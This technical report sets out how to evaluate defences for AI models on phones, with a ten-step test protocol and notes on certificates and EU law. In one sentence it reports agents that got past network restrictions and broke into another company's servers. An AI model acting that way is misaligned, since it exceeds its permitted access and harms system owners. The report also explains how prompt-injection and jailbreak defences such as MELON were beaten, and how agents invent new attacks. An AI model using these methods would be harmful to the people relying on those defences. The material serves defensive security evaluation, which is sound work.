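In a realistic test on a phone, the attacker knows how the TEE masks the weights but not which random numbers it uses. Attackers can learn the masking method because researchers publish many of these designs and the phone's owner can reverse-engineer the software.

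The principle also helps with doubtful cases, such as when a company doesn't reveal which public model it fine-tuned. That choice is part of the design, because it is the same on every phone and the company can't change it after shipping. Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker can work it out. An unpublished base model is closer to a key, but a poor one, because the company can't easily replace it after a leak.

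### What counts as adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. The threat model is the stated list of what the attacker can reach and do. An adaptive attacker might study a masking scheme's source code for months, but couldn't open the TEE if the threat model ruled that out.

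| Test attack | How the tester gets it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark attack | Replays a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier systems |
| Strong attack | Runs a general method with plenty of computing power and careful tuning |
| Adaptive attack | Designs or changes the attack to exploit how this defence works |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a request to summarise the text. If the agent still takes the same action, such as sending an email, MELON treats the text as the source of the instruction.

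A strong search with no information about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time. With access to the MELON paper and code, the search soon found that it could add a note telling the agent to ignore the hidden instructions if it was only summarising, and success rose to 95 per cent.

Athalye and colleagues also conclude from their definition that a defence changed after testing must be tested again with a new attack that takes the change into account, and that testers should combine their attacks case by case. If one attack breaks half of the cases and a second breaks the other half, an attacker who tries both breaks every case, even though each attack scores only 50 per cent alone.

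### How researchers learnt to test this way

Most of these lessons come from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how early defences failed. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting such inputs. A year later, Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at one conference worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker, and they bypassed all seven.

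In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen recent defences they chose from three leading conferences, although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to a different defence.

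One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest numbers in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which numbers are largest, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient gives no useful direction. An attack that follows the gradient fails, but the misleading inputs still exist, and an attacker can search for them by comparing outputs. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried.

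Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks generated during training, is one defence that has held up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models. They attacked twelve defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. They used four methods: following gradients, training another language model to write attacks, an evolutionary search, and a contest with over 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work and checked the successful attacks by hand.

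| Defence | How it works | Success of an automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |

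Benchmark attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the first two defences, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded every time.

These percentages are for attacks written as text, so they don't predict how often an attacker could recover hidden weights. But the designers made the same mistake as ArrowCloak's.

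### An attacker made too weak

Weak tests remain common. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations still use a fixed attack strategy. Zhou and colleagues report that designers of masking schemes similarly tend to show that a few obvious ways to undo a mask fail, then declare it secure. They acknowledge that their own extended scheme has been tested only against an attack designed for older masks.

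Testers can also make an attack too weak by leaving it at its default settings. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, measured how much tuning helps. It scored attacks by how far they remained from forcing a model to produce a chosen text, so lower scores are better for the attacker. Tuning lowered the score of the best existing attack from 4.02 to 2.45 on new targets. A defence that survives an untuned attack may therefore fail against the same attack after routine tuning.

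Comparisons between defences can mislead if the tester adapts attacks to only one of them. *RATION* (2026), which proposes access control for AI agents, let an attacker run the agent up to 200 times per task to refine an attack on the paper's own defence. It did not test the rival defences against attacks designed for them, and it acknowledges that this may underestimate how vulnerable they are. Here the uneven testing put the new defence at a disadvantage, but such testing more often favours the new defence.

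### An attacker made too strong

A tester can also give the attacker advantages that real attackers lack. This may lead a company to reject a useful defence or pay for protection it doesn't need. Research on masking usually assumes the attacker knows the public base model, can record everything outside the TEE, and has some clean labelled data.

A test can fairly assume that the attacker knows the base model only if that model is public. Recording everything outside the TEE is realistic for owners who attack their own phones, but much less so for malware on someone else's phone.

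Zhou and colleagues' attacker gets labelled data by querying the protected model, but still needs suitable inputs and has to understand the outputs. This may look like the weakest assumption. It can be hard to meet with an unfamiliar image classifier, but is easier with a language model, whose inputs and outputs are readable text. Liu and colleagues also broke ArrowCloak without any labelled data or queries, so the scheme would still be vulnerable without this assumption.

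The usual attacker in masking research is therefore realistic in one situation, where a phone's owner attacks a fine-tuned version of a public model. Using the same attacker to judge the risk from malware would exaggerate that risk.

### Trying published attacks on real apps

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that research attacks can be hard to use in practice. In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, they reviewed 25 published attacks, found code for ten and reproduced eight, giving two graduate students up to a week for each project. Fourteen of the 25 relied on signals such as power use, timing or memory traffic, and the team could reproduce only two of those.

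They also collected about 210,000 Android apps and found 16,500 models in them, of which about 3,000 were distinct. They then tried several attacks on these models.

| Attack | What it does | Result on models from real apps |
|---|---|---|
| ModelXRay | Copies unencrypted model files | Copied 49% of the models |
| ModelXtractor | Copies decrypted models from memory | No complete model in ten attempts |
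| DeepSniffer | Infers a model's structure from memory traffic | Failed because of incompatible log files |
| ML-Doctor | Trains a copy on the model's answers | Could not load any of eight models |

Simple copying worked well, while the more sophisticated attacks failed. DeepSniffer and ML-Doctor failed because of software incompatibility, and both worked on the models from their original papers. These failures are weak evidence of security, since a motivated attacker could write a converter.

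The result for ModelXtractor is weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues, who created it, had extracted 18 of the 82 models they selected. At that rate, ten random attempts would all fail about 8 per cent of the time. Some of Nayan and colleagues' attempts also failed because an app required a local bank account or phone number, which many real users would have. The *THEMIS* study's improved version of the method succeeded far more often.

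*SoK* (Huang et al., 2026) gives a more general explanation for the gap between research and practice. In most attacks, the attacker needs the model file and must also overcome some obstacle on the phone.

| Goal | What the attacker must also do |
|---|---|
| Fool the model with altered inputs | Get those inputs past the user, who normally controls the camera or microphone |
| Plant a backdoor | Change a finished, read-only model without anyone noticing |
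| Edit the weights | Find the few that matter, without gradients as a guide |
| Steal the model | Identify, decrypt and rebuild all of it, despite custom encryption and unusual software |
| Drain the battery | Make the attack work on many different chips |

On-device training would remove some of these obstacles, because an attacker could plant a backdoor with poisoned data and use gradients to find which weights to edit. A tester who relied on Huang and colleagues' list for a model trained on the device would therefore underestimate the attacker.

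### When a break counts as a failure

People who consider a defence worthless once an expert has broken it rely on an argument like this:

1. An expert can break the defence within its threat model.
2. Somebody who wants the model will have the necessary skill and equipment.
3. After one person succeeds, others can benefit at little cost.
4. A defence that only raises the cost of an attack doesn't provide real protection.

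The first premise is a matter of experiment, but the other three are disputed.

**Laboratory attacks.** The case for the second premise is that valuable models attract capable thieves. Sun and colleagues estimated that one leaked model could cost the parties involved millions of dollars, enough to pay for a lot of laboratory time. But physical attacks are difficult even in a laboratory. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* reports practical limits on such attacks and confirms them in experiments on a modern commercial AI chip.

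How serious an attack is depends partly on how many devices hold the same secret. If every phone contains the same base weights, a competitor needs to break only one, and can choose which phone to attack and ruin several others in the process. A personal adapter exists only on its owner's phone and in any backups, so an attacker who wanted a thousand people's adapters would have to get a thousand phones. An attack that only a laboratory can carry out is therefore a serious threat to the maker's weights but a much smaller one to most owners' private data.

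**Packaging.** The case for the third premise is that many people can use a tool that one expert built. DeMistify, listed in Huang and colleagues' catalogue, automates finding, extracting and reusing models from apps on a large scale.

Attack tools stop working over time. Nayan and colleagues had the most trouble with projects released more than five years earlier. They also argue that nobody can copy models from memory on a large scale, because someone has to work out how to trigger the model in each app.

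This objection is a good one for attacks that have to work on many people's phones, such as planting backdoors or reading private data. It is much weaker for theft of a shared model, because the thief can distribute the stolen weights and other people can then use them without the tool, even if an update fixes the flaw.

Nasr and colleagues accept defences that rely on computational difficulty, as cryptography does, but not those that a cluster of GPUs could break in 24 hours. They aimed to find out whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break.

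Supporters of partial protection can point out that most attackers aren't experts. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as one part of a larger defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks. Nayan and colleagues consider ordinary encryption highly effective against large-scale copying, even though an app must decrypt its model to use it. There may also be no better option. When Sun and colleagues warned 12 major vendors about the theft of models from apps, five replied, and two already knew about the problem but had no good solution.

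Raising the cost of an attack protects a model if the attack then costs more than the model is worth to the attacker, but that cost is difficult for a tester to measure. Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and needs 400 hours to extract a model that the vendor licenses for $50,000 a year. The theft costs $60,000, so it isn't worthwhile for one company that needs the model for a year. If ten companies split the cost and share the model, each pays $6,000. A useful estimate therefore separates the cost of the first break from the cost of repeating it, and includes equipment, computing and ruined devices as well as labour.

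A successful test attack also gives only an upper limit on the effort needed to break a defence, because somebody may find an easier method. If a team gives up after 400 hours, that doesn't set a lower limit, because the next team might succeed in ten. Cryptographers can estimate a lower limit because many people have spent decades trying to solve the same few mathematical problems, but hardly any defence for on-device models has had that much attention.

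One partial answer is to measure how protection changes as the attacker gets stronger. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) did this for nine defences against adversarial examples, using adaptive attackers who could not see inside the model. A similar test of a masking scheme could vary the attacker's hours, data and access separately. This would show a company which limits on the attacker its protection depends on.

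### Attacks found by AI

Until recently, expertise was the hardest requirement to meet for many attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own careful analysis. AI agents have since weakened that conclusion.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could independently break published defences against adversarial examples. According to *Claudini*, the best agents succeeded on 21 per cent of the real defences and 75 per cent of simplified exercises.

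*Claudini* used agents to invent attack methods. Each agent started with more than 30 published attacks and a program that scored new ones. The agent repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it and used the result to plan the next. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the best published one. Against MetaSecAlign, the new methods reached a success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the best tuned older attack.

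The second result came from an attack that was strong but not adaptive by Athalye and colleagues' definition, because the agents had developed the methods on unrelated models. The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and the best agent did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Each published attack on a masking scheme could therefore make the next one easier for agents to develop.

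*Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence. It should suit masking schemes, because the agent needs a score to optimise and can use the accuracy of the stolen copy.

Reverse-engineering software has become faster too. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on two small programs that 48 people had already analysed. On a seven-point scale of understanding, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well as the ten best people on each task. They took about 11 minutes per program, whereas the people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so attackers can run it on their own hardware, where no provider can block them.

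Agents can also exploit software flaws, and the program inside a TEE may contain some. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 vulnerabilities into working attacks, with a two-hour limit for each, and GPT-5.5 managed 120. These results are for systems with standard defences switched off. Switching them on reduced the success rate substantially, but not to zero. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an incident outside such tests, in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions and break into Hugging Face's servers.

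Doria and colleagues' programs were small, however, and the other six models did much worse than the best people. Large programs may not fit into a model's working memory. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) reports that disguised code still confuses agents, especially if the disguise is unfamiliar, so methods such as renaming layers and adding false ones may still slow them somewhat. None of these studies asked an agent to extract a protected model from a phone or to undo a masking scheme.

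Even so, estimates of effort based on human labour are now too high for many software attacks. The 400-hour attack in the earlier example would take about 56 hours if it were sped up 7.2 times, the largest speed-up that Doria and colleagues measured, and little of that time would require a person. AI agents could also fix many of the compatibility problems that stopped Nayan and colleagues' students. A test that gives human experts a fixed number of hours should therefore let them use current AI agents, or it will underestimate what attackers can do in that time.

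An agent is less useful for physical attacks. It can help plan one or analyse the measurements, but the attacker still needs the equipment and the phone.

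## An evaluation protocol, step by step

Researchers who study model theft have no standard way to test a defence. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences, found that papers often left out even the number of queries an attack needed, and that few considered adaptive attackers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and gives the most detailed guidance since then. It assumes an attacker who sees only a model's answers, so a test on a phone needs extra steps for masked weights, repeated updates and the overhead of protected hardware. The ten steps below combine its advice with these additions.

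### Step 1: State the claim, the asset and the attacker

A laboratory should begin with a sentence that an experiment could prove wrong. For example:

> The attacker owns the phone, controls its operating system, and has the public base model, 670 labelled examples and 100 masked versions of the weights. With one GPU for a week, the attacker cannot build a copy within five percentage points of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

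Writing this down before the experiments stops designers from adjusting the claim to fit the results. Oliynyk and colleagues found that a small minority of the 47 papers stated their threat model explicitly, and that some never tested the one they stated. They also sorted the attackers into 24 types by data, knowledge and access. No type appeared in more than 11 papers, so few of the published results are comparable.

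*Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) recommends stating whether the person who sends requests, the person whose data is at risk and the attacker are the same person. On a phone, the answer depends on the asset, so each asset needs its own claim and test.

### Step 2: Fix the references

The test needs a white-box reference, a black-box reference and the victim model's own accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained the victim further to get their white-box reference, so that reference may differ from the accuracy of the model a company ships.

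The report should also state which weights each copy started from, which 29 of the 47 papers didn't make clear.

The laboratory should then divide the data into training examples for the attacker, validation examples for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. The validation examples count towards the attacker's budget, because a real attacker would have to get labels for them too. If anyone uses the test set to choose settings, the final score will be too high.

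### Step 3: Try the trivial attacks

Trivial attacks take little time and catch mistakes in the test as well as in the defence.

| Trivial attack | What its success reveals |
|---|---|
| Submit the public model unchanged | The margin that defines theft is too wide |
| Train the public model and ignore the masked weights | Any lower score comes from a poor attack |
| Always give the commonest answer | A reference no better than this has failed to train |
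| Search ordinary memory for the original weights | The software leaks what the mathematics hides |
| Put back last month's adapter | The protected hardware doesn't check versions |

The attacker's score in each setting is the best that any attack achieves, including these.

### Step 4: Tune attacks and baselines equally

The attacks in *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, 2025) often matched or beat earlier ones that assumed a stronger attacker. The earlier results therefore probably underestimated what such an attacker could do.

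The attack and the black-box reference should get the same number of trial settings and the same computing time. If a laboratory tunes only the attack, the masked weights appear to leak more than they do, and tuning only the reference makes them appear to leak less. The final training should also be identical, so that the starting weights are the only difference and any gain over the reference comes from the masked weights.

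The laboratory also needs an adaptive attack, for the reasons in the previous section. It should report how well the attack works with each part removed in turn, because a complicated attack may succeed mainly because of one simple step that designers could block.

### Step 5: Vary the attacker's budget

A defence that works against an attacker with 1 per cent of the training data may fail against one with 5 per cent. The laboratory should vary the attacker's labelled data, queries and computing time separately, and report the smallest budget at which the copy counts as stolen. Reasonable amounts of labelled data to test are 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 per cent of the training set.

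Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the number of queries an attacker is allowed to send from the number an attack needs. An attack with a limit of a million queries may stop improving after 50,000, and only the 50,000 measures its efficiency. Attacks that use no real images often need millions. At one query a second, a phone's owner could send a million in 12 days.

If a defence counts queries on each phone, the test should include an attacker with several phones. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes CerberusAI, a testing tool that can simulate such an attacker. One of its example attacks rotates queries among 400 clients and hides them in traffic that is 99 per cent ordinary.

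### Step 6: Repeat over seeds and keys

Training a copy involves random choices, so an attack can fail once and succeed the next time. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five on average, there is a 33 per cent chance that five runs will all fail. It takes 14 runs to bring the chance of every run failing below 5 per cent.

The defence also draws its secret keys at random. Even rare weak keys matter, because a thief who wants the maker's weights needs only one phone with a weak key. If one key in 100 is weak, a test of ten keys will miss the problem 90 per cent of the time, and about 300 keys are needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Testing that many is practical when the attack is fast. ArrowRevelio, Liu and colleagues' attack on ArrowCloak, took 11.5 seconds on BERT, so 300 keys would take about an hour.

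### Step 7: Report the worst case

An average can hide a serious failure. Against Zhou and colleagues' extended masking scheme, which mixes rows and columns, Collapse's copies averaged 1.00 times the black-box reference, as if the masked weights had not helped the attacker.

The average is misleading because three of the nine ratios are below 1. An attacker can always ignore the masked weights and score 1, so the table corrects these three. Its last column shows what share of the gap between the black-box and white-box references the attacker closed, which makes tasks with different ceilings comparable. In QNLI, one of the tasks, the goal is to determine whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

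| Model and task | Black-box reference | Copy | Published ratio | Corrected ratio | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 53.40% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80% | 35.86% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20% | 59.97% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41% | 66.99% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.11% | 70.75% | 1.14 | 1.14 | 29% |
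| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17% | 66.94% | 1.31 | 1.31 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36% | 74.74% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.58% | 67.48% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.53% | 63.96% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mean | | | 1.00 | 1.06 | 10% |

The corrected mean is 1.06 and the worst case is 1.31. Even so, every copy was at least 16 points less accurate than the white-box reference, so none would count as theft by the five-point rule. The scheme resisted this version of Collapse, but the masked weights may have helped the attacker in some settings.

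How much they helped is uncertain, because the worst case depends on a single black-box run that scored close to chance. If a second run reached 67 per cent, that ratio would fall to 1, the worst case to 1.14 and the mean to 1.02.

Zhou and colleagues' test of the extended scheme also omits BERT-Base on QNLI, which their main comparison includes. A fully exposed model has a ratio of 1.42 in that setting, so including it would put the corrected mean between 1.05 and 1.09, and the worst case could be as high as 1.42.

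The correction can itself bias the mean upward. Suppose masked weights reveal nothing, and random variation puts half the ratios at 0.97 and half at 1.03. The true mean is 1.00, but raising the low ratios to 1 increases it to 1.015. A laboratory should therefore average the repeated runs within each setting before making the correction. With only one run per setting, some of the 0.06 here may be noise.

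For private data, the worst case is the most exposed person, so the report should include how many training records an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate.

### Step 8: Test across updates and key changes

Collapse needs four masked versions of the same weights to remove a low-rank mask. A laboratory that recorded only one version would conclude that Collapse doesn't work, but a phone that changed its masks every hour would produce four versions within four hours and about 26,000 over three years.

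The test should cover as many versions as a device would expose in its lifetime. A laboratory can produce these quickly by triggering the changes itself. The test should also include a mask that never changes, since ArrowRevelio needs only one version.

If the phone trains its model, the weights change as well as the masks. The attacker in the test should then be able to choose the training text and record every gradient, output and adapter that a real owner could read. The laboratory should repeat its theft, privacy and refusal tests after 1, 30 and 365 updates. It should also replace the base model at least once, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions.

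### Step 9: Measure the cost on the phone

Zhou and colleagues report that their extended scheme takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak. They timed one block of BERT on a text of 768 tokens, with the TEE running Python code and sending data to the GPU through sockets, a general method for passing data between programs.

| Phase | ArrowCloak | Extended scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 66.5 ms | 139.4 ms |
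| GPU calculation | 6.1 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Transfer between TEE and GPU | 389.6 ms | 312.0 ms |
| Recovery in the TEE | 460.6 ms | 447.0 ms |
| Total | 922.8 ms | 903.3 ms |

The GPU accounts for less than 1 per cent of ArrowCloak's time. At this rate, BERT's 12 blocks would take 11 seconds to process one text, and the protection would take up nearly all of that time.

The extended scheme takes twice as long to mask the data but is still slightly faster overall, because its transfers took 78 milliseconds less. Zhou and colleagues state that the new masks leave transfer essentially unaffected, so this saving probably comes from the prototype and not from the scheme. Excluding transfers, the extended scheme is 11 per cent slower. The comparison also omits how long the same block takes with no protection and how long it takes entirely inside the TEE. Without the second figure, readers can't tell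 whether masking is faster than running the whole block in the TEE.

Counting arithmetic operations would not have predicted these results. Undoing the new mixing on a 768 by 768 layer requires a tiny fraction of the layer's multiplications, but it took 11.6 milliseconds in the TEE, while the GPU finished the whole layer in 0.23 milliseconds. Better code could narrow this gap, and a phone's processor and GPU often share memory, which could reduce the overhead of transfers. However, an engineer who works on AI for phones warns in Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026) that the overhead of copying data can become extremely high there too.

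A phone test should therefore measure at least the following for the protected model, the unprotected model and the model running entirely in the TEE.

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Time | First and later tokens, with the model already loaded and from a cold start |
| Memory | Peak use inside and outside the TEE, and the slowdown of other apps |
| Energy | Battery use per answer and per training run |
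| Heat | Speed at the start, and again once the temperature has levelled off |
| Preparation | Time to change masks or load a new adapter |

Apps can use less memory than a phone's specifications suggest. The same engineer estimates that an app on an 8 GB phone can reliably use only about 2 GB. Tests on an otherwise idle phone will also overstate performance. Wang and colleagues, who built TZ-LLM, filled their board's memory with a stress-testing program to measure how long reserving protected memory took when other software was competing for memory.

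Energy matters most for training. If a defence had doubled the energy per review, training on 405 reviews would have drained the whole battery of the iPhone that Geyko and colleagues used. A 30-second test is too short to show the slowdown that heat causes.

The laboratory should measure preparation time, which is easy to overlook. Phones often generate code for a particular model on the device, and for Apple's NPU this can take over a minute. If a defence builds its masked weights into that code, the phone could have to generate it again every time the mask changes. The laboratory should also look for inputs that take an unusual amount of time or energy to process, because Huang and colleagues describe attacks that deliberately slow a phone's model or drain the battery.

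### Step 10: Invite outside attackers and release the code

Designers tend to test the weaknesses they have already thought of, so outside attackers should test the defence too. They should get the design, the source code, test phones and current AI agents, but not the secret keys. The laboratory can pay for partial results, such as recovering one layer, so that attackers report weaknesses before they have a complete attack. It should also publish failed attempts, with the hours spent on each, so that others don't repeat them.

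Oliynyk and colleagues recommend trying attacks on real services, but warn that stealing a company's model, even for research, can destroy the company's intellectual property. A laboratory can avoid this by attacking its own model in a real app on an ordinary phone.

The release should include the attack and defence code, the random seeds, and the keys from the test, so that others can check whether an attack recovered the right values. Zhou and colleagues published their attack and defence code without any extracted weights. CerberusAI stores a whole experiment in a short settings file, which makes the experiment easy to repeat. If the attack also works on a product that people use, the researchers should tell the vendor before publishing.

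### What security certificates cover

Companies already pay independent laboratories to evaluate chips and system software. Many of these evaluations follow the international standard Common Criteria (ISO 15408) or methods derived from it. The developer makes specific security claims, and the laboratory checks them.

A certificate applies to one fixed version. For example, the *Certification Report* (2026) from CCN, Spain's certification body, covers version 2.0 of a set of requirements for secure chips. Certificates also guarantee less than customers may assume. BSI (2026), Germany's certification body, states on one certificate that it is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

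SESIP adapts Common Criteria to connected devices, and Android's hypervisor, pKVM, reached its top level. According to SIST's *Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP)* (2024), it evaluates the platform, such as the hardware and operating system, and not the finished product. The standard's list of typical assets requires confidentiality for users' local data, makes it optional for code, and doesn't mention model weights. A personal adapter would probably count as user data. If the maker's weights count as code, a platform could pass without keeping them confidential.

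SESIP's basic attacker can prepare by taking apart their own device, but must then attack other people's devices remotely. Developers can add claims about physical access and untrusted software. The standard's examples of physical access include an outdoor doorbell and a device that a stranger handles briefly. None involves an owner trying to extract something from their own phone, which is the main threat to a model maker.

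PSA Certified focuses on the root of trust, the part of a chip that its other security features depend on. Arm donated the scheme to GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, in September 2025, according to GlobalPlatform's *About PSA Certified*. The scheme's second and third levels use SESIP, according to Arm. GlobalPlatform counts more than 250 certified products. David Maidment of Arm told Tech Monitor that 95 per cent of the security problems of AI on devices are ordinary computer science, and that protecting models and their weights belongs to the other 5 per cent.

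These certificates can still support claims about secure start-up, attestation and isolation when the model keeps learning, and SESIP lets product makers reuse a platform's results. But an adapter that changes every night can't have a certificate for each version. An evaluator could instead check the fixed software that trains, signs and restores adapters. The laboratory would still have to test what the adapter reveals and how the model behaves after training.

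### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The first report is due within 24 hours, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

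The Act sets general requirements instead of specific tests. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) lists them, starting with a level of security appropriate to the risks and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when a product goes on sale. A company that relied on ArrowCloak to protect a product covered by the Act could have trouble meeting the second requirement, because researchers have published two attacks that break ArrowCloak.

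It is less clear whether the Act covers theft by a phone's owner. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. Owners who extract a model from their own phones have that permission, so the maker would probably not have to report the vulnerability. Malware that stole a personal adapter would not have the owner's permission, so the maker might have to report it.

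A model that keeps learning on the device might also undergo a "substantial modification", which makes a product legally new. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises draft guidance from the European Commission, explains that whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Regulators decide case by case, considering the product's purpose, its compliance and any change in risk. On those criteria, nightly training that the manufacturer planned for and assessed seems unlikely to qualify, but an outside developer's adapter that gave the model a new purpose might. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that, apart from the reporting duties, the Act generally applies to older products, such as phones sold before December 2027, only if someone substantially modifies them later.

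Some products also fall under the EU's AI Act, which has its own cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Under the European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too. Neither law limits how much a masked model may leak or how far its refusals may weaken as it learns.

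### Reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | One testable sentence, written before the experiments |
| Asset | Exact weights, task accuracy, general capability, private data or behaviour |
| Attacker | Access, knowledge, equipment, and whether the attacker owns the device |
| Exclusions | Attacks that the claim doesn't cover, such as side channels |
| Base model | Public or secret, and the starting weights of every copy |
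| References | Scores for the victim, white box and black box, and how each was tuned |
| Trivial attacks | The best score without using the protected weights |
| Adaptive attack | What it exploits in this defence, and what each part contributes |
| Budgets | Data, queries, computing time and hours of work, and the point at which theft succeeds |
| Repeats | Number of seeds and keys, with the range of results |
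| Results | Every setting, the corrected mean, the worst case and any missing settings |
| Privacy | Records found at a low false-positive rate, and the total privacy loss over all updates |
| Training access | Every gradient, output and adapter that the attacker can read |
| Changes over time | Results after many updates, new masks, a new base model and a rollback |
| Behaviour | Refusals and accuracy, compared with a fixed early version |
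| Cost | Phone model, time, memory, energy and heat, compared with no protection and a full TEE |
| Certificates | The exact version and claims that each one covers |
| Outside review | Who attacked the system, for how long, and what failed |
| Release | Code, settings, seeds and test keys |
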